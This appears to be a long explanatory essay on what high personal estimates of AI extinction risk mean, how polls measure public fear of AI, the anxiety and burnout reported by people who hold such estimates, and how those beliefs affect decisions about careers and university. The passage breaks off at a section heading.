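# How high AI risk estimates change people's lives, and whether that cost is a reason not to examine the arguments

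## What a high AI risk estimate is and who holds one

A high AI risk estimate is a personal probability, of roughly 10% or more, that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe within the holder's expected lifetime. People informally call this probability p(doom). Public figures' estimates range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Some people with high estimates say the number has caused them anxiety or despair, or led them to change careers, save less, or reconsider having children.

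A person's "timelines" are their estimate of when AI will match or exceed human ability at most work. "Short" timelines put that within a few years. Someone can have short timelines without a high p(doom), for example if they expect very capable AI by 2029 and also expect it to go well. Someone with both fears a catastrophe within the span of a degree course or a mortgage.

### One number, two meanings

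Suppose Maya and Tom both put AI risk at 20%. Maya means the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. Tom means the chance that by 2100 people will have permanently lost control of their future to AI systems, though most people may still be alive.

The two figures are easier to compare as yearly risks, meaning the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If that chance, r, stays constant, the probability over n years is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Maya's 20% over ten years is about 2.2% a year. Tom's 20% over 74 years is about 0.3% a year, which implies only a 3% chance in the decade that frightens Maya. Whether Tom's estimate is high also depends on how much longer he expects to live. If he expects another 50 years, his figure implies about a 14% chance within his lifetime, which is a high estimate if loss of control counts as a comparable catastrophe. If he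 expects another 25 years, the chance is about 7%, which is not high.

Real estimates are just as easy to misread. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about 20% for human extinction as a result of building powerful AI, and about 50% for the broader outcome that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building it. Quoting only the 50% as his p(doom) leaves out both the outcome he meant and the condition that powerful AI is built. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given more than 50% as his own impression and 10–20% once he takes everything into account, including other people's opinions.

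### Extinction, unemployment and an unrecognisable world

Reports of "AI anxiety" often combine several concerns, whereas a p(doom) figure at least refers to a catastrophe. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) opens with talk of human extinction, then quotes a therapist, who attributes much of the anxiety to an uncertain job market, and a student, whose main concern is privacy.

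The distinction matters because the two fears give people reasons to behave differently. Someone who expects to lose her job has a reason to save more, while someone who expects nobody to be alive in 2040 has a reason to save less. If a survey doesn't separate the two fears, their effects on saving could cancel out and look like no effect.

Fear for jobs is common and growing. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Fear of a transformed world is harder to measure. Elon University (2025) asked how people's interactions with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would change "the essence of being human" by 2035. A quarter expected change mostly for the worse, 9% mostly for the better, and 41% a fairly equal mixture, while a fifth didn't know. The sample was 1,005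 US adults in July 2025, according to Elon University's *Poll* (2025). People can fear this kind of change and still assume that humanity will survive.

### How the estimates spread

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "P(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI. For years it remained shorthand among the forum's regulars and some AI researchers. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the risks. In a survey that year, AI researchers gave a mean probability of 14.4% for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The median was only 5%, because a minority with much higher estimates pulled up the mean.

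On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a large model. In a thread on X, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He wrote that the people building it earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade."

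Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also reported that Hubinger admitted Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger and Coxon both said that current models could not cause extinction. Hubinger's p(doom) figure is unusually clear because he gave an outcome, the death of all humans, and a time frame.

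Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested. He therefore had no stake in talking up the company's value, which answers the charge that his warning was marketing. It doesn't establish what his colleagues believe, which outsiders know mostly through him. Hubinger's reply is better evidence of their views, though it comes from one man.

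The alarm spread quickly. Posts by Coxon and a colleague drew hundreds of millions of views, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Two parents approached Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey game to ask what was going on. Traffic to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sold more books in a day than he usually does in a week. "The message never broke containment until now," he told the Journal. But an executive coach who spoke to about a dozen chief executives that Thursday found none who took the threat to humanity seriously.

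The Journal also described the view that AI will lead to extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts. That is compatible with Hubinger's estimate, because a person who puts the risk at a little over 10% still thinks survival is much more likely than extinction.

### What the polls measured

Soares was right about attention, but many Americans had been telling pollsters for some time that AI might end humanity. YouGov asked about it in an early survey of more than 20,000 adults. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) ran a smaller survey in October 2025, and *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports its result on human destruction. After the resignation, the research firm Public First ran a poll for Politico, and Quinnipiac University's pollsters returned to the subject in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the Politico poll in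 detail.

| Poll | Sample of US adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 20,810 | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| Yahoo/YouGov, result from SmarterArticles | 1,770; 23–27 October 2025; ±3.1 points | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Politico/Public First, from Blaze Media | 2,064; 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
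| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

The differences in wording make it unsafe to read the last column from top to bottom as a rising trend, although SmarterArticles says that the September events moved the numbers. Someone who sees a "moderate risk" of destruction might well have told YouGov a year earlier that destruction was not very likely. "Concerned" is even looser, since a person can be concerned about something she thinks has a one in a thousand chance. Quinnipiac did ask one question that can be compared with its March poll, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March.

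Some of these answers concern people misusing AI rather than machines that escape control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found the same order. It also found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about its other effects, so some of the apparent fear of extinction may be economic fear.

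Figures on young adults are even less specific. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans under 30 who said they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026, the first majority in that age group. The question doesn't distinguish a 22-year-old who worries about finding a first job from one who expects to die before 40. The CNN poll of September 2026, which The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* summarises, has the same limitation. In that poll, three-quarters of Americans said AI's rapid growth left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited.

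None of the four questions in the table asks for a numerical probability within the respondent's lifetime, so the polls don't show how many Americans hold a high AI risk estimate. The closest figure is the 17% who told Public First that destruction was almost certain, but they may have been thinking of a distant century.

### Agreeing with a pollster and changing a life

A pollster supplies the topic and the possible answers, so people can respond in a few seconds without having thought about AI risk before or thinking about it again. To change someone's life, a belief has to come to mind unprompted when they are deciding, for example, whether to start a four-year degree or pay into a pension. It also needs a rough probability and date, because "somewhat likely, someday" is too vague to guide either decision.

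SmarterArticles emphasizes this gap. In the survey where 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. The largest protest organised specifically around AI safety, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. AI was not among the 16 national worries Gallup measured in March.

The Gallup point is weak, since respondents can't choose a worry that is missing from the list. The protest took place six months before Coxon resigned. CNN's poll also points the other way, since nearly two-thirds of registered voters said AI and data centres would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress, although data centres raise local complaints that have little to do with extinction. More fundamentally, inaction is poor evidence of disbelief, because a person may think a catastrophe is likely and see nothing useful to do about it.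 The comparison does support a narrower conclusion, that a majority in a poll doesn't show how many people have changed their plans.

Evidence about people who hold a high estimate comes from first-person posts, surveys, therapists' reports and press profiles. Posts give the most detail about how a person got from an argument to a decision, but someone who accepted a 20% estimate and carried on as before has little to post about. Surveys can count such people, but most question each person only once, so it is unclear whether the belief or the distress came first.

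Therapists see only people who seek help. Jenny and Justin Matthews, the couple in the CBS News piece on anxiety, said more of their clients felt anxious about AI, but the piece gives no count and doesn't separate fear of extinction from fear about work. Press profiles give more detail than surveys, but reporters look for vivid cases. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who stopped on her walk home from her children's school while reading the warnings. One such case shows that a reaction occurs, but not how common it is.

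All four are open to a selection effect, a pattern caused by who adopts a belief or answers a survey, rather than by what the belief does to them. The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments about AI risk, and 100 of them were already anxious. Half of the anxious readers and a tenth of the other 900 come away with a high estimate. That makes 140 believers, of whom 50 (36%) are anxious. Of the 860 who were unconvinced, 50 (about 6%) are anxious. In a survey, anxiety would be about six times as common among believers, even though the belief made no one anxious.

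The effect could also run the other way if people who expect to find the belief unbearable avoid the arguments and so are never counted. Justin Matthews, for example, advises against researching AI when worry is the motive. "Let's not give in to that fear," he told CBS News. That is easy to accept as advice to an anxious client on a bad evening, but it is much less clear whether the personal harm from such a belief is a reason not to look into it at all.

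## Anxiety, despair and chronic strain

Distress over a high estimate can be anxiety, despair, grief or chronic strain, and much of it falls short of a clinical disorder. Some people who describe this distress say it began pleasantly.

### From excitement to exhaustion

Luisa Rodriguez hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers aimed at large global problems. In June 2026 she interviewed Spencer Greenberg, who runs a self-improvement website, about the psychological toll of such work. To prepare, she spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks.

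Rodriguez told Greenberg that she felt a high when she first came to believe in these risks. She thought she had learned something important that few people took seriously, and the ideas themselves were enjoyable, almost like good science fiction. The therapists had told her that this reaction was fairly common. Greenberg agreed, saying that people like to have special knowledge about the fate of the world and that the belief can also bring purpose and community.

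According to the therapists, the high can give way to a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. People feel they can't slow down, and they compulsively check news sites and X. A powerful new model, a blog post arguing for shorter timelines or a setback for regulation can alarm them again.

Greenberg thinks checking sustains the fear, even though it feels like keeping watch on a danger. He compared it to a friend who is afraid of flying. The friend flies regularly, which should have cured him, but he studies the weather reports before every trip and cancels if they look doubtful. As a result, he learns only that flying is safe for someone who checks the weather. The comparison is flawed because flying really is safe, while a person with a p(doom) of 30% doesn't think the world is. Rodriguez raised this objection herself and answered that reading every story about AI doesn't make anyone safer.

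The therapists see more burnout as people spend longer on these problems, often in a cycle of sprints and crashes. Others lose hope when they find the problem is harder than they had thought, and some conclude that nothing they do matters. Greenberg compares this state to that of a person trapped in a cave with enough food and water but nothing worth doing, who eventually just lies around. He acknowledges that not everyone accepts his model of depression.

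Grief can arrive more suddenly. One person sought counselling after their AI timelines shortened by about 20 years within a few months. They compared it to receiving a terminal diagnosis, with the same uncertainty and few people to share the suffering. They may well be more isolated than a patient, whose friends usually believe the diagnosis. The comparison is less useful for judging the odds, because doctors base a prognosis on what happened to earlier patients, and nobody has records of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI.

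In another account, a content writer tried ChatGPT, worried about her job and decided to find out as much as she could. She soon came across Hinton, who had just left Google, and went from fearing for her job to fearing for her life. She looked for someone less pessimistic but found Yudkowsky, who was even more pessimistic. She then spent a month searching for a reassuring expert consensus, and after that spent every free moment collecting timelines and p(doom) estimates from anyone who sounded credible. She compared the result to getting diagnoses from about 30 different doctors. She felt paralysed because she could see no way to help. She had school-level maths and some basic HTML, and her friends and family thought the subject was ridiculous.

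Her case suggests that the early excitement depends on feeling able to contribute. Rodriguez saw an opportunity to do important work, whereas the writer saw a threat she could do nothing about. The evidence that excitement gives way to exhaustion comes from a couple of therapists and from people's recollections of their own lives, so it doesn't show how many new believers go through this sequence.

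### Six cases from a therapist

Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety, has used six characters to describe the patterns he sees and changed their details so that nobody could recognise his clients.

- Alex is an engineer at a start-up that works on ageing. He expects AI either to kill everyone or to solve ageing without him, so he quits. He then wonders whether there is any point in exercising or flossing his teeth.
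- Bella was anxious before she heard of AI risk. She can't tell whether she has one year left or five, and her therapist makes things worse by treating the fear as irrational.
- Chang studies the inner workings of AI models. The subject has taken over his life, down to a tattoo of a paperclip, a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He has nobody nearby to talk to about it, and his family shows only mild curiosity.
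- Dmitry, a student, works harder than he ever has, burns out, and becomes depressed because he can no longer work.
- Ezra, a recent graduate, applies to a number of AI safety organisations, and all of them reject him. He takes another job to pay his bills and feels sad about it.
- Francesca, an academic computer scientist, finds the arguments convincing. So many leading researchers dismiss them that she sometimes doubts her own judgement.

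Only Alex and Bella suffer directly from the forecast. Chang is lonely, Dmitry overworks, Ezra can't get the job he wants and Francesca feels out of step with her profession. A therapist who had never heard of AI risk would recognise all four problems, but believing the forecast helped lead these people into them. Without that belief, Dmitry probably wouldn't have worked so hard and Ezra probably wouldn't have applied for those jobs. Ivanov was illustrating a range of problems, so his cases don't show how common each one is.

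Therapists with a more general clientele also report hearing more about AI. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reports on a New York Times interview with Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley. Thompson said that fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday and that even clients outside the technology industry had them. Mark Wilkes, another therapist, wrote of "techistential dread", a term broad enough to cover uncertainty about whether any new technology will help or hurt. Coleman's article appeared on 6 October 2026, less than a month after Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the news, so some increase is plausible. But neither these therapists nor the two interviewed by CBS News gave counts, and all of them were describing AI worry in general.

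### Threat without a way to act

Research on health campaigns may explain the content writer's paralysis. In 1992 Kim Witte, a communication scholar, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages about dangers such as smoking or HIV change some people's behaviour but not others'.

In Witte's model, people first judge how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they stop paying attention. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge their efficacy, Witte's term for whether a response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who judge their efficacy to be high try to control the danger, for example by giving up smoking. Those who judge it to be low try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or dismissing whoever raised it.

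Extinction is about as severe as a threat can be, and most people can do very little about it. A smoker can cut her own risk substantially by quitting, but a content writer who emails her representative about AI changes hers by an amount too small to notice. Witte's model therefore predicts that many people who find the warnings frightening will turn away from them, and so won't be counted among those who believe them.

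Despair is a plausible outcome for someone who can neither act nor stop thinking about the risk, though it isn't one of the model's standard outcomes. Some of the people Greenberg surveyed said their anxiety fell once they began to work on the problem, even in a small way. One person's work can hardly have changed the risk much, so their anxiety probably fell because they felt able to do something, as Witte's model would suggest. The survey may have missed people whom the work made more anxious, because they may have already left the field.

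Later analyses of the experiments only partly support Witte. In 2000 she and Mike Allen pooled earlier studies and found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when the message also gave people confidence that they could respond, and produced the most defensiveness when it didn't. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok applied stricter criteria, keeping only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

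Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about fear appeals in 2015, after combining 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. They found that the appeals moved people modestly in the intended direction, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do, but they didn't backfire without it.

That is evidence against the idea that a frightening message without a remedy usually drives people away. It is much weaker evidence about despair, because Tannenbaum's team looked at attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A message could change all three as intended and still leave someone miserable. Most of the research also concerns risks that people can reduce for themselves, so it is uncertain how well it applies to AI risk, which they mostly can't.

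### What Greenberg's survey found

The most detailed figures come from a survey that Greenberg's team ran for the 80,000 Hours podcast interview. His organisation, Clearer Thinking, posted an open call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Clearer Thinking asked current and former workers on "high-impact problems" to fill in an anonymous questionnaire on the psychological challenges of their work. It didn't mention the podcast in the call, but the call closely matches the survey, so at least some respondents probably came through it.

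Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Rodriguez (2026) puts the total at about 80 in her written summary. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

The median respondent ticked six difficulties from a list. The most common was trouble switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), some experience of burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry around work (54%). Fewer reported loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), work-related relationship difficulties (28%) and fear of death, their own or others' (22%). Just over half (52%) said their difficulties at least moderately harmed their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

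But very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. When Rodriguez asked how so many people could be thinking of leaving without being clinically anxious or depressed, Greenberg replied that those diagnoses cover only some of the ways people struggle.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Even with a random sample, the 54% figure for anxiety would have a margin of error of about 13 points with 60 answers and 9 points with 110. The respondents weren't a random sample, and a call for a survey on psychological challenges is likely to attract people who have them. It may also miss people who burned out badly enough to stop reading the forum, even though former workers were welcome.

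The list probably raised some of the numbers. When respondents described their difficulties in their own words, about 9% mentioned fear of death, compared with 22% who had ticked it. About 13% mentioned loneliness or relationship problems, although 32% had ticked loneliness and 28% relationships. People don't write down everything that troubles them, so the true figures may lie in between.

The survey covered people working on animal welfare and other causes as well as AI safety, though it is often cited as evidence about AI safety workers. A campaigner against factory farming may be unable to switch off because animals are suffering today, and may have no opinion about AI. Greenberg and Rodriguez gave combined results for all the causes, which don't show how the AI safety workers fared separately.

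Even a survey confined to AI safety could include people with low estimates and miss people with high ones. A researcher can think the chance of catastrophe is 3% and devote her career to making it 2%. The content writer, who feared she might be dead within three years, had no connection with the field and wouldn't have been eligible.

Fear of death and hopelessness, the difficulties most clearly connected with extinction, were much less common than overwork, guilt and self-doubt. The therapists' account could explain this, since a person who feels that the world is in urgent danger will find it hard to stop working at six. But many people in demanding jobs also find it hard to stop, so the overwork may not be due to beliefs about AI.

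### The comparison with academia

One reader of the results made that argument by setting them beside figures for early-career academics, which a GPT model had found.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder in one study; 17% had clinically significant symptoms in another |
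| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 26.5% had symptoms of a depressive disorder in one study; 24% had clinically significant symptoms in another |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely, during the COVID pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

The reader suspected that much of the distress in AI safety comes from long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers. The reader added that people in the field have a motive to attribute their distress to the exceptional importance of their work instead, because that explanation is flattering.

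The two columns measure different things. Greenberg's respondents counted as anxious if they ticked "anxiety or worry", whereas the academics had to report symptoms of a disorder. Since very few of Greenberg's respondents seemed to have a disorder, they may well have been clinically healthier than the academics. The comparison does show that roughly this amount of strain can arise in a workplace where nobody expects the world to end.

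Another reader objected that academia is a poor comparison because its notoriously bad mental health comes from low pay, more PhDs than posts and little job security. AI safety is comparatively well funded. If its workers are just as distressed without those pressures, the reader argued, something else must be causing their distress, and constant contact with catastrophic risk is an obvious candidate.

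This reply works only if people in AI safety have more secure jobs. Kelly Bene, another participant in the discussion, doubted it because so many positions in the field are short fellowships that lead to another application. Some pay well, but many last only a few months, whereas postdoctoral researchers generally have funding for a year or more. If the two fields share many of the same ordinary pressures, similar levels of distress can't show how much extinction risk adds to the strain, and Bene did not conclude that it adds little.

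Insecure work is a rival explanation for distress, but it can also be a way the belief causes it. Suppose a software engineer leaves a permanent job because she thinks AI may kill her children. She spends two years moving between three-month fellowships and starts losing sleep over the rent. A researcher who compared her only with other people in insecure jobs might find that her belief made no difference to her anxiety, yet without the belief she would still have the permanent job. The same problem arises if someone who works 70 hours a week because he thinks the stakes justify it is compared only with people who work similar hours.

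There are two effects to measure. The total effect of the belief includes the results of everything people do because of it. The direct effect is the dread that would remain if the engineer had formed the same estimate but kept her job. The total effect matters most to someone who expects to change careers if the arguments convince her, while the direct effect is a better guide to how the belief might harm someone who knows she would keep her job either way.

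### Does the belief cause the distress?

Prior anxiety might explain what happened to the content writer, though job insecurity can't. She described herself as prone to existential anxiety and to fixating on particular subjects, and said she had worked herself up over a series of worst-case scenarios before. Bella was also an anxious person. Greenberg, who finds the risks frightening, says he has been a worrier all his life. All three may therefore be examples of the selection effect, in which anxiety comes before the belief.

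However, prior anxiety doesn't show that the belief did no harm. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of the psychiatric literature, Jo (2026) treats anxiety about AI as a stress response that can amplify a person's existing vulnerabilities. If that is right, a high risk estimate could seriously harm someone like Bella but hardly harm a calmer person. An average over both would then understate the danger to Bella and overstate it for calmer people.

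The person who compared their experience to a terminal diagnosis provides somewhat better evidence that the belief caused the distress, because they sought help when their timelines shortened. A change in mood that follows a change in belief is stronger evidence than the two simply occurring together. But strain may also make short timelines more believable, and one person's recollection can't establish which came first.

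In another account, someone who had sought therapy for depression and anxiety was having a particularly bad time. They noticed that they felt better during periods when they deliberately avoided the subject of AI risk, even though their beliefs about it hadn't changed. They may have found the subject easier to avoid when they already felt well. But if the observation holds for others, the harm depends heavily on how much time a person spends dwelling on the risk, and two people with the same 20% estimate could be affected very differently.

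Some people with high estimates report little or no distress. A 21-year-old who had burned out and become very depressed over AI said about a year later that they no longer felt stressed or anxious about impending doom, which they still considered possible and perhaps likely. They had worked hard on their mental health after the depression and a breakup. Another person said they were happy most days, though they grieved more than most people.

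These cases show that a person can hold a high estimate without being miserable, but not how common that is.

The closest thing to such a count comes from effective altruism, the movement whose forum carried Greenberg's survey and through which many people first encounter arguments about extinction. According to *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, most respondents to the movement's 2022 survey said their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. This survey was larger and more representative than the ones specifically about mental health. But people who leave the movement because of bad experiences are less likely to answer its surveys, and someone can be involved by donating to malaria charities without ever thinking about AI. The result is mild evidence against the view that contact with these ideas usually does harm.

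### What studies of the public measure

A survey of the general public would avoid some of these problems, because it would include people with high estimates who have never considered a job in AI safety. But research on "AI anxiety" is mostly about other fears.

Jo divides AI anxiety into five kinds, only one of which is about the survival of humanity. The other four involve keeping up with the technology, losing one's job or role, distrust of AI systems that people can't control, and the blurring of the line between humans and machines. AI anxiety isn't a recognised diagnosis, and Jo considers the evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms limited.

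Jo cites a study of 217 Romanian adults in which people with more AI-related "technostress", the strain of using digital technology, also had more anxiety. Technostress accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so anxious people may have found the technology more stressful to begin with. People can also find AI tools exhausting at work without thinking about extinction.

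The standard questionnaires have a similar gap. Jo presents the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale as representative, and *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* lists the same four areas for it as Jo does: learning to use AI, losing one's job to it, its misuse and unforeseeable social consequences, and machines that seem too human. Extinction is not one of them, although fear of unforeseeable consequences comes close. A student who loses sleep over extinction could therefore score lower overall than one who is worried about exams and employment. If high scorers turn out to be more depressed, that would not show that fear of extinction is the reason.

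*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* surveyed 300 people and reported that 96% had a fear of death and 92.7% had anxiety about meaninglessness. It interpreted these results in light of rapid advances in AI. But one of the survey's statements, which 90% of participants agreed with, doesn't mention AI: "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety".

People feared death long before computers existed, so agreement with that statement can't be attributed to AI. Only 22% of Greenberg's respondents, who included people working to prevent human extinction, selected fear of death as a difficulty. The two surveys differed in their questions and respondents, but it would still be strange if AI had made fear of death four times as common among the public as among people whose work involves thinking about catastrophe.

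### How to separate cause from selection

The simplest improvement would be to follow people over time. Researchers could recruit several thousand people who had not yet looked into AI risk and question them every three months. They would ask which outcome each person had in mind, how likely it was and by what date, so that they didn't count a fear of unemployment as a fear of extinction. They would also give standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and ask about employment, working hours and time spent on AI news.

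If people's anxiety tended to rise after their estimates did, that would suggest that the belief was harming them, whereas selection would better explain anxiety that tended to rise first. The order alone wouldn't prove causation, though. Losing a job to AI, for example, could raise someone's estimate in March and her anxiety in June without the estimate causing the anxiety.

An experiment would deal with this problem. Researchers can't assign beliefs at random, but they could randomly choose which applicants to a course on AI risk take it now and which wait a year. The two groups would start out equally anxious on average, so any later difference beyond chance would be due to the course.

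Suppose that by the end of the year 30% of those who took the course held a high estimate, compared with 10% of those still waiting, and that 14% of the first group had high anxiety scores, compared with 12% of the second. The course would have produced 20 extra believers and two extra anxious people in every hundred. The effect of the belief would be

(14% − 12%) / (30% − 10%) = 10%.

So among people who came to hold a high estimate because of the course, the belief would have made one in ten anxious. This calculation assumes that the course affects anxiety only by changing people's estimates, which is doubtful. Vivid lectures might frighten people who remain unconvinced, and new friends might cheer up people who are convinced. Giving the waiting group a course on another grim subject, such as nuclear war, would help to account for both effects. Researchers would also need about 4,400 people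 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 14%.

They would also have to choose their audience carefully. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average risk estimate among 89 participants at a Harvard University event rose from 50.5% beforehand to 56.9% afterwards. Beliefs can therefore change measurably after a single event, although this one had no comparison group. But 57% of the participants had already put the risk at 40% or higher before the event. An experiment on such an audience would mostly show the effect of making already alarmed people slightly more alarmed.

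The timing of the last questionnaire also matters. If the therapists are right about the early high, people who had just finished the course might feel better than those on the waiting list, and the strain might not appear until months later.

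## Careers and education

Some courses on AI risk aim to change what people do as well as what they believe. The organisers of one early course wanted participants to learn about alignment, feel motivated to work on it and find openings. They offered places to 342 people, and estimated that only 18 of them were already working on AI safety.

### From an estimate to a new job

The argument for changing careers is that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its probability could be worth a working life. Few people work on preventing it, so one more might make a real difference. If powerful AI is only a few years away, that person needs to start soon. A qualification whose benefits come only after a decade is also worth less to someone who doubts that the profession, or humanity, will last that long.

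About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the probability of extinction by one in ten million would save 800 lives on average across possible futures. Nobody can measure a change that small, or rule out that a particular person's work has no effect or does slight harm. The result is also the same whether the risk is 30% or 3%, provided the person can lower it by the same amount.

The AI safety field is small. Kelly Bene, who doubted that it offers secure jobs, cited a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The true figure is probably higher. Even so, a small field may not be able to use everyone who wants to join.

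In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek reviewed about three years of writing on who the field needs. She found many promising junior researchers but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Generalist jobs, such as running programmes, seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. A person who is right about the risk may therefore still be unsuited to the available jobs.

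Someone who suits a job still adds little by taking it if another candidate would have done it almost as well, although that candidate is then free to do something else. This matters less where employers struggle to fill posts. Zurek lists research managers and senior operations staff among the hardest people to find, which favours an experienced manager over a talented 20-year-old.

Being wrong about when AI will arrive can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a student could leave university now and do one unit of useful work a year, or study for three more years and then do one and a half units a year. Both plans would produce the same total after nine years. Leaving is better if AI makes her work pointless before then, and staying is better if it takes longer.

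If she thinks she is equally likely to have five years or 20, leaving produces 12.5 units on average and staying produces 14.25. She should finish her degree, even though there is a 50% chance that she will wish she had left. She should leave only if she thinks her work would matter nearly three times as much in the five-year case, perhaps because fewer people would have had time to help.

The risk of dying before graduation is a fairly weak reason to drop out. At Maya's yearly risk of 2.2%, a student starting a four-year degree has a 91% chance of reaching the end before any catastrophe. A qualification that pays off in ten years keeps 80% of its expected value, and the yearly risk would have to be about 6.7% to reduce that to 50%. At most estimates, the case for dropping out therefore depends much more on short timelines than on p(doom).

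Short timelines also weaken the case for rushing in. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, as AI took over more of it, but still to want people who could judge which research was worth doing. A student who leaves university early because AI is advancing quickly may therefore arrive with the skills it is replacing. Teichman was summarising impressions, though, and MATS has not formally checked how accurate its 2024 report on the same subject proved to be.

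### Leaving university, work and old causes

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later left. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes, as quoted in Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks. Blair thought the current approach to building it would lead to human extinction in a large majority of scenarios.

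She left when many other students were dropping out to join AI start-ups. A university's count of students who left "because of AI" would not distinguish her from those who hoped to get rich from it.

Others have changed fields after qualifying. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong discussion from around 2022, one person said they were moving from particle physics to alignment, partly out of altruism and partly because they didn't want to die or lose their friends. Another had planned to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. They were dropping that plan because the field had plenty of money and timelines had shortened, and were spending more time studying alignment. They had little confidence that they could help, but thought not trying would be foolish and bad for them psychologically.

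Zurek, a more recent example, had organised an effective altruism community before entering AI safety, and had been in the field for only four months when she published her review in 2026. A six-month fellowship took her to the San Francisco Bay Area, gave her a mentor and let her learn full-time. She couldn't imagine an outsider entering the field without similar help.

Resignations from AI companies are easier to find because they make news, as Coxon's did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected that to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Few people who resign have that much to lose or such good prospects afterwards. Kokotajlo went on to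 found a research group, the AI Futures Project.

Full-time protest is rarer. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that the company stop trying to build superintelligence. He had climbed a bridge in Washington three years earlier to protest over abortion rights, so AI risk seems to have changed his cause more than his way of life.

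### The doctor who stayed in medicine

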